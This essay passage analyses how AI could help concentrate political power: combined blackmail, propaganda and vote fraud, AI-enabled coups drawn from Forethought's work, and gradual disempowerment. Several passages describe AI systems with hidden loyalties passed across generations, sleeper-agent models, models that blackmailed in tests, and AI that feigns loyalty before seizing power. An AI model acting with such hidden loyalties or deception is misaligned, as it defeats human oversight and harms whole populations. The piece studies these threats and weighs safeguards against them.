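Blackmail, manipulation and voting fraud each have serious weaknesses when used alone, but they might work better together. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that different harms from AI could interact and become much worse than they would be separately. For example, surveillance and hacking could supply material for blackmail while disinformation weakened elections. He considers this plausible enough to investigate but does not claim that it has happened.

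The link between data and threats is the best established. A police officer who knows about a particular train ticket is harder to ignore than a general warning to behave. The Golden Shield Project made threats specific in this way before modern AI, and Belarus and Turkey now use facial recognition for a similar purpose. These are threats of open punishment, and there is still no published case of a government using AI to search for private secrets and blackmail people with them on a large scale.

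Threats have also silenced people who could expose fraud. Golos, Russia's leading independent election monitoring group, collected reports of violations from observers across the country for more than two decades. Police arrested its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, in August 2023, seven months before a presidential election. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in May 2025, and Golos closed that July. The authorities used an ordinary prosecution, and nothing suggests they needed AI. Venezuela's opposition showed that such intimidation can fail when thousands of people hold copies of the evidence.

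It is less clear that propaganda makes people believe a false result. A survey experiment that Reuter and Szakonyi ran after Russia's 2016 parliamentary election provides some indirect evidence. People became less willing to support ruling-party candidates when they learned that those candidates had committed fraud. The drop was especially large among the party's strongest supporters, who were also the most likely to have believed that elections were fair. A ruler therefore has good reason to maintain that belief, but the experiment didn't test whether propaganda had caused it.

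A false election result may also seem more plausible if it matches what people already expect. If propaganda and fake accounts have made a leader look popular for months, an announced 60% of the vote will surprise fewer people, and those who voted against the leader may conclude they were in the minority. This follows from Kuran's model, but nobody seems to have measured the effect with AI-made propaganda in a real election.

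Blackmail, propaganda and vote fraud can also undermine one another. Open threats make it harder to claim that people support the government willingly, which is why the autocrats Guriev and Treisman describe hide them. An archive of secrets can bring down the government that keeps it, as Montesinos's tapes did in Peru. A government that has frightened everyone into praising it will learn little from what they write online, however good its software is. No country is known to have combined AI-assisted versions of all three into one working system.

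### Ruling without helpers

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end that dependence and let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why helpers matter. Most soldiers in a coup want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince them that everyone else has already joined. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and wait. If nobody objects, the claim starts to look true. A minority of the army can win this way even if most soldiers dislike the plotters, because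 those soldiers don't know they are the majority.

Silence helps the plotters in a coup, the reverse of how Kuran's crowds work. Coups fail quite often because soldiers belong to the same society as everyone else. Davidson thinks a US president who wanted to seize power would get little help from soldiers, who are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

Robots that replaced those soldiers would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during an international crisis. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some of them may carry it out. A president could similarly remove civil servants' power to refuse by replacing them with AI systems that put presidential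 orders first.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its systems to make the next generation loyal to that person, and each generation could pass the hidden loyalty on until some loyal systems controlled weapons. In the interview, Davidson suggested that it might be enough for 10% of a military's AI systems to be loyal in this way if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they receive a particular signal, though none has done anything like this outside a test.

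A small group might instead get exclusive use of AI much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Such AI would help most in the long political struggles in which elected leaders gradually remove the limits on their power. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez went to prison after a failed military coup, later won the presidency, and then took over the country's institutions from within.

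These scenarios need AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields. To replace soldiers and manual workers, it would also have to control robots as capable as people. In April 2025 Forethought called these capabilities far beyond existing systems. AI has improved a lot since then, mainly at computer work, but no government has replaced its army or civil service with machines. The argument is a forecast supported by reasoning about how coups work, and Forethought believes safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels.

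### Slower ways to lose control

Rose Hadshar also worries about routes that involve no coup. In an interview with Qureshi, she described a future United States that still holds elections. Party insiders use AI to help choose candidates, and the AI favours people who suit the companies that built it. Most voters have no job, so they choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because the handouts keep growing. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

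In this scenario, people lose power mainly because nobody needs their work any more, so a strike would achieve nothing. Hadshar expects the changes to reinforce each other, since people with less economic power are less able to resist, and people who rely on slanted AI may not notice what is happening.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that elites have always depended on other people to work, invent things and fight, which gave them reasons to pay for schools and share some power. If machines did all of that better, elites would gain from undoing those reforms and would have no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho considers this an unlikely extreme worth preparing for, and also thinks AI might bring abundance and unusual freedom.

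In the Chinese counties Xu studied, officials who could identify their opponents spent less on keeping everyone else content. This fits the argument that governments spend less on keeping people content when they need less goodwill. But these officials still needed people's labour and taxes, so the finding only weakly supports a forecast about a world without human work.

Both accounts face the objection that people who already have the vote could use it to protect themselves. Taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds would be popular if most voters had lost their jobs, and Carvalho himself recommends strong competition policy. Whether voters would succeed depends largely on timing, because they have much more leverage while the economy still depends on them.

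### What could stop it

Courts, parliaments and armies already have experience limiting ambitious leaders, and they could extend those limits to AI. Forethought recommends that military AI follow the law, that governments buy it from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Independent experts could also examine models for hidden loyalties. These measures would have to be in place before the systems are deployed, because a leader who already commands a loyal robot army has little reason to accept new rules.

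Some safeguards reduce one risk but increase another. Hadshar points out that government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely, but also makes it easier for officials to misuse the companies' systems. Similarly, checks for hidden loyalties would prevent a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to switch its models off if a government used them to seize power.

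Rival countries have ended or outlasted many dictatorships. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind countries that its citizens could see were richer. Such competition should continue unless one country's AI gives it power over all the others, which Bales assumes won't happen in the coming decades. Hadshar is less sure, and adds that several AI-run powers might agree to divide the world between them and use AI to enforce the agreement permanently. She acknowledges that this may never be technically possible.

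AI can also help the people a ruler wants to control. It could help large groups coordinate and give courts the same analytical help as the president. A ruler would still have an advantage where the tools depend on private data or very large amounts of computing power. Plotters can also use software to coordinate.

The idea of ruling without helpers also faces a practical objection, because AI needs people to make the chips, run the data centres and update the models. Russia needs foreign chips and competent contractors. China's government relies on companies such as Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners, according to a book by Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo described in Hendrix (2026), *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*. Forethought would answer that robots could eventually do this work. Until they can, a ruler who replaces a million officials with AI may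 depend less on the public but much more on a few thousand engineers.

### Who is best placed to do it?

A sitting government already has most of what it needs to subordinate a population, including police, courts, tax records and often influence over television. It may also run the body that counts the votes. In a democracy, different institutions hold these powers, so an elected leader would first have to bring them under one person's control. The danger is greatest where a government has already done much of this and also has access to the best AI. Today, mainly the United States and China have that access. China already has one-party rule, while the United States still has independent courts and states that run their own elections.

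An outside state can steal data, run fake accounts and attack election computers, but it can't arrest anyone or announce the election result. Foreign powers that have controlled other countries for long periods have usually had troops there or a cooperative local government, as the Soviet Union did in East Germany. An outside state's most effective use of AI may be to equip an ally. The Insider reports that Russian facial recognition software has appeared in Iran, and that Russia helped an Iranian mobile operator build a system for monitoring calls and internet use.

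A leading AI company has unusual advantages, because it can slant an assistant that millions of people use and its staff are best placed to make a model secretly loyal to someone. Carvalho suggests that such a company could one day have the effect of a general strike by cutting off AI that a country's economy depends on. But companies have no police or army, and governments can fine, break up or seize them. After Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese regulators in October 2020, he disappeared from public view for about three months, and the authorities stopped his finance company from selling shares. A company would be a serious contender for power only if its systems already controlled weapons or government departments that people could not quickly take back.

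An AI system acting for itself is the hardest case to judge. The models that used blackmail in tests did not come close to governing anyone. Such a system would need computers and electricity, and for now people control both. It would be in a much stronger position in a state that had already handed its army and administration to machines. Forethought considers a coup leader whose AI systems only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed at first, but the systems could then take power from the leader, who would have no human soldiers left to stop them.
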